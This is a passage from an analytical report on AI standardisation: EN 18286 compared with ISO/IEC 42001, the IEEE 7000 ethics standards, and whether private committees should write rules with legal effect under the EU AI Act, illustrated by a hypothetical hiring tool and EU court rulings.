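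Under the draft EN 18286, the provider chooses how to show that it complies with each requirement that applies. It can use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, common specifications written by the Commission, another standard, its own technical solution, or a combination of these. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and follows a solution it developed from a detailed risk assessment. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 does not let the provider decide that a requirement is unnecessary.

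Much of the rest of the draft covers the product's life cycle, including design, testing, deployment, suppliers, changes and monitoring. Changes need particular care because AI developers often retrain their systems. Under the Act, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. A provider that expects to retrain its product every month therefore has a strong reason to describe the retraining and its limits before the first sale.

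The draft EN 18286 treats fundamental rights more explicitly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but some of this material is optional. Its definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights and covers psychological, societal and economic harm. The severity of a risk depends partly on how many people it affects, whether the damage is reversible, and whether the people affected are children or others at disproportionate risk. An informative annex describes how to consult interested parties about their rights, and a note suggests other checks, such as review by independent experts, but neither is mandatory. A provider could therefore probably conform without consulting anyone its system assesses.

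The draft of EN 18286 also depends on prEN 18228, JTC 21's planned risk management standard, for its definitions of risk, harm, severity and fundamental rights, and prEN 18228 was itself only a working draft at the time. Providers can already apply the definitions because EN 18286 reproduces them in full. But if JTC 21 changes them before it publishes the risk management standard, it will have to revise EN 18286 or leave providers with two versions of the definitions.

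### From enquiry to citation

National bodies had twelve weeks to vote and comment during the enquiry, which opened in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026 and then promoted it strongly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared, "This standard changes everything." CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said that experts from the consumer group ANEC had contributed from the beginning, and promised consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Nobody could yet have tested that promise, because the legal duty that the standard supports does not apply until December 2027.

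BSI went further at its own launch in July, writing that the standard provided "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". At that point it did not, because the Commission had not cited the standard. The claim was also too broad, because the standard supports only Article 17. BSI sells the standard and related services, so it had a commercial interest in describing the benefit generously.

The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October, by Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a page on the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es. Because the Commission can cite a standard with restrictions, a provider needs to read the decision alongside the standard and its annex on legal coverage. The citation has legal effect only under EU law. A British company can buy EN 18286 as a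 British Standard, but it gains the presumption of conformity only for systems that fall under the AI Act.

### One hiring tool under both standards

Suppose a company of 30 people sells the hiring tool from the earlier examples. Each year the tool wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants, including 150 (7.5%) of the 2,000 applicants over 55.

If the company adopts ISO/IEC 42001, it writes an AI policy, names someone responsible for the tool and assesses its impact. The assessment should reveal the problem with older applicants if the company tests for it. Management then decides how to treat the risk. It might pay for better training data, or it might decide that this costs too much, tell employers to review rejections and accept the remaining risk. The auditor checks that the company made the assessment, gave reasons for its choice of controls and followed its plan. If so, the company can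 receive a certificate even if the 7.5% has not changed. The company must still obey discrimination law, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to take account of its legal obligations, but the certificate does not prove that it has met them.

Under EN 18286, the company first lists what the AI Act requires of a hiring tool, then has to show how it meets each requirement, including those on data and accuracy. The difference between age groups is now a risk to a fundamental right. The Act lets a provider accept a remaining risk only if it can judge that risk acceptable in terms of harm to people, so the company cannot use its profit margin to justify the 150 rejections.

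The company must also add to its files a compliance strategy, technical documentation for the tool, a plan for monitoring it after sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If an employer's data later shows that the tool has broken the rules against age discrimination, the company may have to report this to the authorities as a serious incident. ISO/IEC 42001 would have required a plan for telling users about incidents, but it does not itself require companies to report them to a regulator. The company may have less to write than a large competitor because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, also simplified documentation for small and medium-sized firms.

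| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The activities the company chooses to include | The AI systems it must manage under the Act |
| Aim | The company's own objectives for AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Errors affecting older applicants | Recorded in an impact assessment and weighed by management | A risk to fundamental rights that the company must control |
| Choice left to the company | Which controls it needs | How to meet each legal requirement |
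| After sale | Monitoring and communication as planned | Monitoring, corrections and reports to authorities |
| Outside check | An auditor, if the company wants a certificate | None required before sale; authorities can inspect later |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 it covers |

For most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the AI Act lets providers assess themselves. Smith explains that an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to examine the quality management system only for certain biometric systems. A company that provides hiring tools could therefore have an auditor visit every year for a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which has no effect under the Act, and then declare for itself that it meets the mandatory requirements. The audits might still be worth paying for, because the company may be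 able to reuse the work. BSI advises companies that already have ISO/IEC 42001 to use a mapping between their system and the Act.

EN 18286 also does not settle whether the tool itself is lawful. The company's management system is presumed to meet Article 17, but the harmonised standards on risk, data and accuracy are unfinished. Until the Commission cites them, the company has to defend its own methods in those areas. If an authority finds that the tool breaches the Act's accuracy requirement, good management procedures will not excuse the breach.

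### Can a harmful product pass?

Critics of process standards argue that they let a company document a harmful product instead of fixing it. The hiring tool shows that this can happen under ISO/IEC 42001, because complete records of an unfair system can satisfy an auditor. The argument is weaker for EN 18286, because the company's procedures must be designed to make the product lawful. But because the company assesses itself, it could apply those procedures badly and still sell the tool until an authority noticed.

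A management system certificate does not certify a product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers might think the product had been tested. This rule is difficult to apply to software, which often has no packaging. A logo on the web page where a company sells its hiring tool can create much the same impression without appearing on the tool. Certification bodies and companies also have an incentive to let customers believe a certificate covers more than it does.

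Auditors also have a limited view of a company, because they visit for a few days, usually by appointment, and look at samples. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certification body TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system under EU medical device law. The company prepared for the visits and hid the evidence, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law gave such bodies no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. The company deceived its auditors deliberately, so the case doesn't show how often audits miss honest mistakes. But an auditor who relies on a company's records can know only what those records show, and few auditors will retrain or independently test an AI model.

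Defenders of process standards reply that many harms have no agreed outcome to measure. Committees cannot set a limit on unfairness when experts disagree about which kind of equality matters. Mistakes in hiring are also hard to count in practice, because an employer sees how the people it hired perform but never how the rejected applicants would have done, so it does not automatically learn that it made 200 mistakes.

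That reply is sound as far as a pass mark is concerned, but it is much less convincing as an objection to measurement. Suppose the tool rejects 80% of applicants in every age group, or 8,000 people, and recruiters recheck 400 of those rejections at random. If they recognise every mistake, they can expect to find about ten. That would give only a rough total, somewhere between 100 and 370 wrongful rejections a year with 95% confidence. The pattern would be clearer:

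- about 80 of the 400 would be over 55, with seven or eight mistakes among them
- about 320 would be younger, with two or three mistakes

A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance. The sample would cost €5,000, based on the earlier price of €100,000 for rechecking every rejection. Recruiters make mistakes too, so the result would not perfectly measure who could do the job, but the company and its customers would learn far more from it than from a record that someone had considered bias.

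A standard could therefore require every provider of hiring software to use the same sampling method and report the result, without setting a maximum error rate. Regulators could then compare products, and the committee would have data when it discussed a limit. This would also suit the Commission's preference for reproducible tests.

Outcome tests have weaknesses too. A tool can pass in March and get worse after retraining in April, or work well for applicants to a bank and badly for applicants to a hospital. Companies also learn to do well on a known test. Procedures for monitoring and controlling changes are meant to catch these problems, and no single test can replace them. The criticism of process standards is strongest where a provider's only evidence is its management system. In the EU, the planned standards on risk, data and accuracy could add the measurements that a management system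 lacks, if their drafters can agree to include them.

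## Ethics guidance: what happens when values are put through a standards process

People use the term "ethics standard" for three kinds of document. A statement of principles lists values that designers should respect, such as privacy or human rights. A procedure sets out how an organisation should identify the values its product affects and record what it did about them. A specification defines a measurable property that a tester can check in the finished product, such as whether a robot can explain its last action. IEEE has published all three since 2016.

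### Principles: *Ethically Aligned Design*

IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred people from universities, companies and governments wrote it in eight committees, on subjects ranging from personal data to autonomous weapons. One committee's co-chair recalled in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* that most meetings were held by phone, on a very demanding timetable. IEEE published a second version a year later, with five new sections, and received more than 500 pages of comments on the two drafts.

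More than a thousand experts had contributed to IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* by 2019, when IEEE published what it called the first edition. It sets out eight principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their own data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Its recommendations include applying property law to AI systems and measuring their success by human well-being as well as profit. It also recommends that governments and industry identify decisions that nobody should ever delegate to a machine, but the summary does not name any.

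Seven of the eight principles use "shall", the word standards use for requirements. Developers "shall guard against all potential misuses", for example, which nobody could do in full, so no developer could pass an audit that applied the sentence literally. That problem does not arise here because the document is not a standard and nobody can claim conformity with it. The board of IEEE's standards association endorsed it and offered it to governments and businesses for consideration, but it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily IEEE's.

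The 2019 edition left out chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of very advanced AI. The weapons committee had recommended in 2016 that technical organisations accept the need for meaningful human control. IEEE said the three chapters were not ready in time and could appear later. When it reviewed the text, IEEE also considered its need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active, so timing may not have been the only reason.

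The 2016 draft had already acknowledged that the values to build into AI systems are not universal and can conflict. A standard that listed the correct values would not have accounted for this.

### From principles to the 7000 series

By the end of 2016, IEEE had approved three standards projects, on ethical design, transparency and data privacy. By 2019 the series had grown to 14, including projects on children's data, systems that nudge people's behaviour, the trustworthiness of news sources, and facial analysis. The committees behind *Ethically Aligned Design* inspired many of the projects.

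IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical design, took five years to develop. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna and vice-chair of the working group, wrote the first draft in 2017, building on her own textbook. She describes the process in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022). After two surveys of its members, the group decided not to focus on AI, because that would have narrowed the standard's purpose. It also decided that engineers should identify the relevant values for each product rather than work from a list. The group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots, and the standard passed in 2021 with 93% approval.

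The published text, which ISO and IEC reissued as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), lists the working group's members and all 77 voters. Outsiders can't get such a list for JTC 21. Of the 77 voters, 18 had also helped to draft the text, but this hardly affected the result. If nobody abstained, approval among the other 59 was still about 92%. A large majority of engineers, philosophers and consultants could support an ethics standard, perhaps because they did not have to agree on which values matter most.

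### IEEE 7000 step by step

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) illustrates the method with an app that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop so staff can find and help them.

The team first describes what the app will do, where people will use it and whom it will affect. Besides customers, this includes sales staff, who are easier to overlook even though the app could reveal how quickly each of them responds.

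The team and representatives of the stakeholders then look for values by answering three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- What good and harm would the system do if many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- How would it change people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team members' own principles does it affect that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

They can add a fourth question from a local philosophical or religious tradition. In three case studies, each stakeholder came up with 16 to 19 values on average.

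A specialist called a "value lead" guides the discussion and has to stop participants from relying on a ready-made list of values. Spiekermann and Winkler support this rule with a student exercise. Students who read such a list named privacy as the most important issue for the shop app. Students who visited the shop instead found that customers cared most about getting help and would share their location in return. But the second group had also talked to customers, which may explain the difference better than the list does.

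Next, the team groups the answers into core values and the qualities that people associate with them. Because stakeholders rarely think of everything, the team checks each group against the law and the philosophical literature. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the organisation's leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own principles. Existing ethical guidelines also affect the ranking. The shop's customers may rank help above privacy, but data protection law can be a reason to rank privacy higher.

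The team turns each quality into an "ethical value requirement", with a testable threshold where possible. It then asks what could prevent the app from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, and records any remaining risk. A numbered "value register" links every control to the value it protects. For the shop, two chains in the register might look like this:

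| | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Quick access to staff | Informed consent |
| Requirement | Staff reach a customer within two minutes | Nine in ten test customers can say what the app records |
| Threat | Too few staff at busy times | Customers agree without reading a long notice |
| Control | Extra staff on Saturdays | One short sentence in large type before tracking starts |

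The design includes the Saturday staff as well as the software. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that managers have to meet some requirements themselves, because a help button only works if staff come when someone presses it.

A second shop could follow the same steps, rank privacy first and install call buttons on the walls instead of tracking anyone. Both shops could conform to IEEE 7000. An auditor could check whether each had consulted people, ranked the values and kept its register, but could not determine which had made the better choice.

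### Measuring transparency and bias

IEEE 7001 treats transparency as a measurable property, grading an autonomous system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, a manual with example situations earns a low grade. A robot that can explain why it has just done something earns a higher grade, and one that can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation earns a higher grade still. Two testers who disagree about whether robots should care for the elderly can therefore agree on a robot's grade, but a customer or regulator still has to decide what grade a care robot needs.

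Bias can also be measured, but IEEE 7003 is more like the ethical design standard. *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes IEEE 7003 as a set of processes to define, measure and mitigate bias. A company could use these processes to find the gap between age groups in the earlier hiring example, but it would still have to decide how large a gap to accept.

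### Trials of IEEE 7000

The most detailed trial tested only the step of identifying values. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) asked 71 information-systems students in Vienna to plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The students first made a conventional product roadmap based on technical trends, competitors and customers' needs. After six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they analysed the product again using the three questions. The researchers counted each idea only once, so the second column below contains only new ideas.

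| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Added by the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas linked to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The students thought of harms such as exhausted couriers and children who lose their creativity from constantly playing with a digital toy. Strikingly, no roadmap mentioned any harms, but this is partly because the roadmap task did not ask for them, whereas the first ethical question did. A control group asked only to list ten ways the product could hurt someone might have done just as well.

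The ethical questions also always came second, after students had spent hours on the product. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomise the order and advise caution with the statistics. The fixed order affects their comparison of the theories too. Duty ethics produced only 2.5 new value ideas per participant, against 9.3 for utilitarianism, but it came last, after students had used up many of their ideas.

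Reports from real projects are mostly favourable. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform said the method changed 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 possible harms and 63 benefits, but the company had already fixed its business purpose and its managers were reluctant to change it. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* interviews an Austrian consultancy that used the standard in an education project.

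These accounts come from IEEE or people who helped write the standard, and none compares finished products designed with and without the standard. Such a comparison would need a measure of how ethical a product is. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) lists the difficulty of finding such a measure among the method's open challenges.

### Why SC 42 wrote a report without requirements

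SC 42 published its own document on ethics, ISO/IEC TR 24368, in 2022. It summarises ethical theories, human rights and common principles such as fairness and human control, and gives examples of good practice. According to its scope statement, it is not intended to promote any particular set of values. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements.

SC 42's discussions are not public, so outsiders can only infer why it chose a technical report. The lower voting threshold for technical reports may have played a part, but countries were willing to approve requirements on ethics. In November 2022, ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as a full international standard through SC 7, SC 42's sister committee for software engineering. The more likely obstacle is the report's content. IEEE 7000 describes steps, which a committee can require without ranking values, whereas SC 42's report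 surveys competing values and contains little that a committee could require without choosing among them.

### What 50 standards experts said about fairness

In their 2025 study *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi asked whether standards could make large language models fairer. They interviewed 50 experts, deliberately chosen for their different interests. Some wrote standards, some worked for rival industry groups, and others used standards in government or business. One interviewee explained why interviewing only standards writers would not have been enough, saying that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". This kind of sample can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

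The interviewees generally thought that international standards could help. They credited the main bodies with a strong reputation, robust procedures, wide membership and a record of influential standards. SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But the interviewees also identified four main problems:

- **Adoption:** companies have few reasons to use AI standards and feel overwhelmed by the number of competing documents.
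- **Participation:** civil society, small firms and poorer countries take little part. One interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.
- **Speed:** an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, while developers update their models so often that a certificate could soon lose its value.
- **Values:** many doubted that technical committees could settle moral questions.

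Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that a group had nearly settled.

Language models also make fairness harder to define. A tester can count a hiring tool's decisions for each group of applicants, but a chatbot produces text for many purposes, and other companies build products on the same model.

One interviewee said that when committees deal with values, they tend to settle what a "proper procedure" is and leave the ethical question open. SC 42's report on bias does not resolve the ethical question either. Roberts and Ziosi point out that it treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

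Another interviewee mentioned the American "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the most successful group's rate may indicate discrimination. The interviewee thought a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom, which is probably too strong. British law has no such numerical test, though, so passing it would not prove that a tool was lawful. The rule can also miss serious unfairness. The hiring tool in the earlier sampling example passes because it selects 20% of applicants in every age group, but it wrongly rejects older applicants twelve times as often as younger ones.

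Roberts and Ziosi rejected the idea that newer organisations should replace the traditional bodies, the way the IETF did for internet standards. They argued that companies needed common internet standards to connect their products, but have much less reason to agree on rules that protect other people. They also doubted that faster procedures would be enough, since these would still be slow compared with AI development and could weaken consensus.

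They favour a division of labour. ISO and IEC would write general rules on well-understood problems, and more agile groups, such as the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed tests. They also recommend small, continuing grants and better training for under-represented participants.

This plan would probably produce tests sooner, but someone would still have to choose between values. Whoever writes a fairness test has to decide whether to compare selection rates or wrongful rejections. Under the plan, an industry consortium could make that choice while involving fewer countries and civil-society groups than SC 42 does.

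### Can a committee decide which values win?

These cases support the argument that consensus bodies can standardise how people consider values, but not which values should take priority. Committee members can agree on whom to consult and what to record because this commits none of them to a particular result. But no technical test can determine whether help matters more than privacy.

Safety standards show that the argument is too strong. The European standard for playground equipment, EN 1176, allows children to fall from up to three metres if the surface below is soft enough. A lower limit would prevent some injuries but make playgrounds duller, so the committee had to weigh safety against adventure. The limit on how hot household appliances can get involves a similar choice between preventing burns and keeping costs down. The consumer group ANEC tried and failed to lower that limit, which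 shows that a committee can also choose badly.

Fairness differs from these cases because people disagree about the goal itself. Everyone on a playground committee wants fewer broken bones and can count them in the same way, so members can bargain over a number. In a dispute about hiring, the two sides may want different kinds of equality, and there may be no compromise that either considers fair. Playground committees also have decades of accident records to draw on, while no equivalent records exist for rejected applicants.

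A law could settle the dispute about hiring by specifying which kind of equality counts. A committee could then define the test and negotiate a limit, much as it does for falls. Even some safety standards leave part of the decision to others. IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability, and designers use a risk assessment to work out which one they need.

Where a standard sets only a procedure, a company may be able to choose its own ethics. IEEE 7000, *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), provides good evidence of this. Three of its seven ranking criteria refer to the leaders' maxims, the organisation's principles and its business mission. The standard also emphasises top executives' commitment to establishing and upholding organisational values. Its abstract refers to communication with "selected stakeholders",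 so a company that sells hiring software could consult employers at length and hear from few rejected applicants.

The standard's defenders can reply that the law still applies, that the criteria forbid using people merely as a means, and that the register makes choices visible. A manager who puts speed before fairness has to record that choice. The record is useful to a colleague who objects or a court that later obtains it, but much less useful to applicants who never see it.

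Fixing the values in advance would not alone solve this. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) compares IEEE 7000 with EbD-AI, a framework that applies a fixed set of values throughout a system's life. Both are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the values can ignore the framework.

A procedure is also not entirely neutral between values. IEEE 7000's three questions come from Western moral philosophy, and the question about local traditions is an addition to them. All three direct attention mainly to people and society. In the Vienna trial, only 1.1% of the values that students identified using these three questions concerned the environment, even though one of the products was a bicycle delivery service.

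## Whether private bodies should write rules with legal effect

An organisation that follows IEEE 7000 can rank helpfulness above privacy, but nobody else has to accept its ranking. A harmonised standard for the AI Act has much more force once the European Commission has cited it, because providers that follow it then gain a presumption of conformity. Critics object that this lets private committees decide how much risk the public must bear. Defenders answer that the committees only supply technical detail, under public supervision, as they have done for other EU product laws since 1985.

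### The delegation argument

Critics differ in emphasis, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI Act leaves important terms open, such as how much risk is "acceptable".
2. Harmonised standards settle what those terms mean in practice.
3. The choices involved affect fundamental rights.
4. People who answer to the public should make such choices.
5. Standards committees do not answer to the public.
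6. Therefore, standards committees should not make these choices.

The Act's wording supports premise 1. Article 9 requires a provider to judge the remaining risk of a high-risk system "acceptable" but does not specify a level. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative". Defenders can point out that most product laws use such terms and that other laws narrow them. For example, an applicant rejected because of her age can sue under discrimination law, whatever a standard permits. But discrimination law does not specify how often a hiring tool may make ordinary mistakes, so a wide range of choices remains.

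Premise 2 is harder to defend. Standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in another way, though this may be difficult in practice. The European Ombudsman noted in a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following a harmonised standard can be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standardisation.

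A better objection is that the committees may not settle the open terms, because they often agree on a procedure and leave the hard choice to the company. The earlier hiring tool wrongly rejected 2% of applicants, and rechecking its rejections would have reduced this to 0.5%. The committee would decide what "acceptable" means if it set a limit of 1%, but it would leave that decision to the company's managers if it only required each provider to choose a limit and record its reasons. An authority that thought 2% too high would then have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Neither the committee nor the managers answer to the public, so a vaguer standard does not avoid the problem. It may make it worse, since consumer and trade union experts at least have a place on the committee.

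The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards sharpens this dilemma. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, a harmonised standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements but should also leave no room for arbitrary choices. Setting a limit of 1% comes close to interpreting the word "acceptable", while letting each provider pick its own limit leaves room for arbitrary choices. The drafters of a risk management standard can meet both criteria only if the law already defines what is acceptable.

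Defenders can answer premise 3 by saying that much of the work is plainly technical, such as choosing the file format of a log, which affects nobody's rights. But the same standard might also have to specify whether a hiring tool keeps every applicant's score or only the final decision. An engineer may see this as a question of storage costs, but an older applicant needs the scores to prove that she scored as well as younger ones. The European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), pointed out that the Act is unusual in applying a method developed for product safety to fundamental rights. Premise 3 is therefore true of some clauses but not others, and the same working group usually writes both.

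Democracies often delegate decisions, which makes premise 4 less obvious than it looks. Central banks set interest rates, and medicines agencies decide which side effects are tolerable. Members of parliament could not sensibly vote on every error rate. Usually, under these arrangements, the legislature sets the aim, the public can find out who made a decision and why, and someone accountable can reverse it. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about bodies that managed a scrap metal scheme, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a European authority could give such bodies clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion. Premise 4 would therefore be more defensible if it allowed delegation to private committees whose work the public can see and correct.

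So whether premise 5 is true depends on those two conditions. The committees' members are not elected, and the civil-society groups among them cannot vote. But the Commission can monitor the drafting and reject the finished standard, and the Court of Justice has twice ruled on the consequences of a cited standard's legal effect.

### *James Elliott*: a cited standard is part of EU law

In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells, and the builder sued after the floors and walls cracked. The contract referred to a standard for such stone that implemented a harmonised European standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that court had the power to interpret the European standard.

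In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, reasoning that authorities have to look at the standard's provisions to know whether the presumption of conformity applies. The Court accepted that a private body had written the text, but described it as a measure that implements the law, within limits strictly defined by the law's essential requirements and under the Commission's management and monitoring. It also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the disputed stone was good enough under the contract.

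This reasoning, from a case about crushed stone, applies less well to AI. Essential requirements can strictly limit a standard only if they are reasonably precise, and the AI Act's term "acceptable" is not. The Court in *James Elliott* did not consider a law that leaves the balance between profit and fundamental rights so open, though a defender of the AI Act's method could still cite the case as approval of the system in general. The Court also did not decide whether a court could strike down the text of a standard, and it did not apply the limits in *Meroni* to CEN.

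The European Commission says that after the ruling it revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for officials on checking standards, and began publishing references in the legislation section of the Official Journal instead of the notices section. It also mentions its manual on standardisation, but the version it cites dates from 2015, a year before the ruling.

### *Public.Resource.Org*: free access to that law

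If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, including one on children's chemistry sets. The Commission rejected the request to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

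The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024. EU rules on access to documents allow an institution to withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because the rule of law requires free access to the law. It did not decide whether standards are protected by copyright, so the ruling gives people a right to obtain a cited standard from the Commission but leaves unclear what else they may do with it.

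The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. On this reading, the right begins only then, so the ruling did not cover EN 18286 between its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation on 14 October, although companies were already buying it.

### Drafts, minutes and membership lists

Neither ruling decided who may see the records of how a standard was made. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, points out that in *Public.Resource.Org* the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished and approved standards but took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

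The European Commission thinks the principle of free access to the law does not apply to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect. It believes it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC. It adds that anyone can read and comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry.

This is a fair reading of the ruling, but it leaves open whether another public interest could justify disclosure. A bill before the European Parliament has no legal effect either, yet the Court held in *Turco* (2008) that the Council, which represents national governments, should in principle disclose its lawyers' advice on draft legislation, because openness lets citizens see the reasons behind a law. The Court might refuse to extend this principle to standards, which are not legislation, but lack of legal effect cannot by itself justify withholding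 a document. The commercial argument is also stronger for draft standards, which CEN-CENELEC's members sell, than for working group minutes or attendance lists, which nobody sells.

When asked for membership lists, the European Commission mainly answers that it does not hold them. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with the agendas and minutes of the committee's second working group, which drafted EN 18286. The Commission replied in August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Yet five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act, and a few of their colleagues, can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' internal platform. EU law gives the public access to documents that an institution holds, and it is not obvious whether being able to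 open a file on someone else's platform counts as holding it.

This gap could matter more now that the Commission has cited EN 18286. Courts sometimes use a law's drafting history to interpret unclear provisions. If a court had to interpret the standard in this way, it would need minutes that the public cannot read.

### The public controls and their use

The Commission says its role begins before drafting and continues after citation. National governments and the European Parliament have a smaller role.

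| Control | Who can use it | Use for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Request that sets the subject and terms | Commission | Requests in 2023 and 2025 |
| Observers in the committee | Commission | Seven officials, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act |
| Review of unfinished drafts | Commission | All drafts in February 2025; the cybersecurity draft again late that year |
| Refusal to cite | Commission | None so far; it cited EN 18286, the only one of the requested standards finished by late 2026 |
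| Formal objection | A member state or Parliament | EN 18286 had been in the Official Journal for less than two months by early December 2026 |
| Common specifications | Commission | None |

The observers attend plenaries and working groups, where they try to catch problems that would later prevent citation. The European Commission says finished standards often failed for such problems when it relied on outside consultants to assess them. The two observers from other units are less active. The 2025 request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

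The February 2025 review was the most extensive check. About a dozen officials from the European Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre read every draft and compared it with the checklist used for finished standards. The Commission says that JTC 21 learned what gaps remained and that its own staff learned they could do the work without consultants.

These are real faults, since a provider cannot comply with a risk standard that refers to tests the accuracy standard never defines. But the Commission's summary does not address whether any draft allowed too much risk to people's rights, which is the concern behind the delegation argument. The Commission has also said that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements. It can therefore reject a 2% limit as too lenient if "acceptable" is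 a legal term, but not if the limit is technical content, and the stated division of responsibilities does not settle which it is.

The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard is stronger, and it sometimes uses it, as it did in the earlier case of the lift buttons. It also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 before JTC 21 could offer it for the AI Act. But the threat of refusal is less credible when standards are late, because each refusal prolongs the time in which companies have duties but no recognised way to meet them. Lawmakers gave the Commission more time to be strict when they postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

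A formal objection lets elected politicians intervene only indirectly, because the Commission decides whether it succeeds, after consulting national officials. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2021 that Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards. It does have one over some rules that the Commission adopts under powers delegated by a law. If Parliament thought a cited standard tolerated too much bias and the Commission disagreed, Parliament would have to go to court or help change the AI Act.

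Common specifications would take the committees out of the process. Under Article 41 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no cited standard covers the requirement or will soon. National governments vote on the text. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines in both requests, so the Commission had a reason to act. In February 2026 it preferred to keep supporting JTC 21, but said it might issue guidance to cover the gaps.

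For critics of delegation, common specifications have clear advantages, because a public authority writes them and the Official Journal publishes the whole text free. But they are not a complete remedy, because the Commission is less directly accountable than a parliament and would have to get much of its expertise from the same companies. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that copyright is unresolved and must be dealt with if the specifications are to be accessible and compatible with international rules. For example, if the Commission copied a useful clause from an ISO standard, ISO might object to its free publication.

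### The Ombudsman's inquiry

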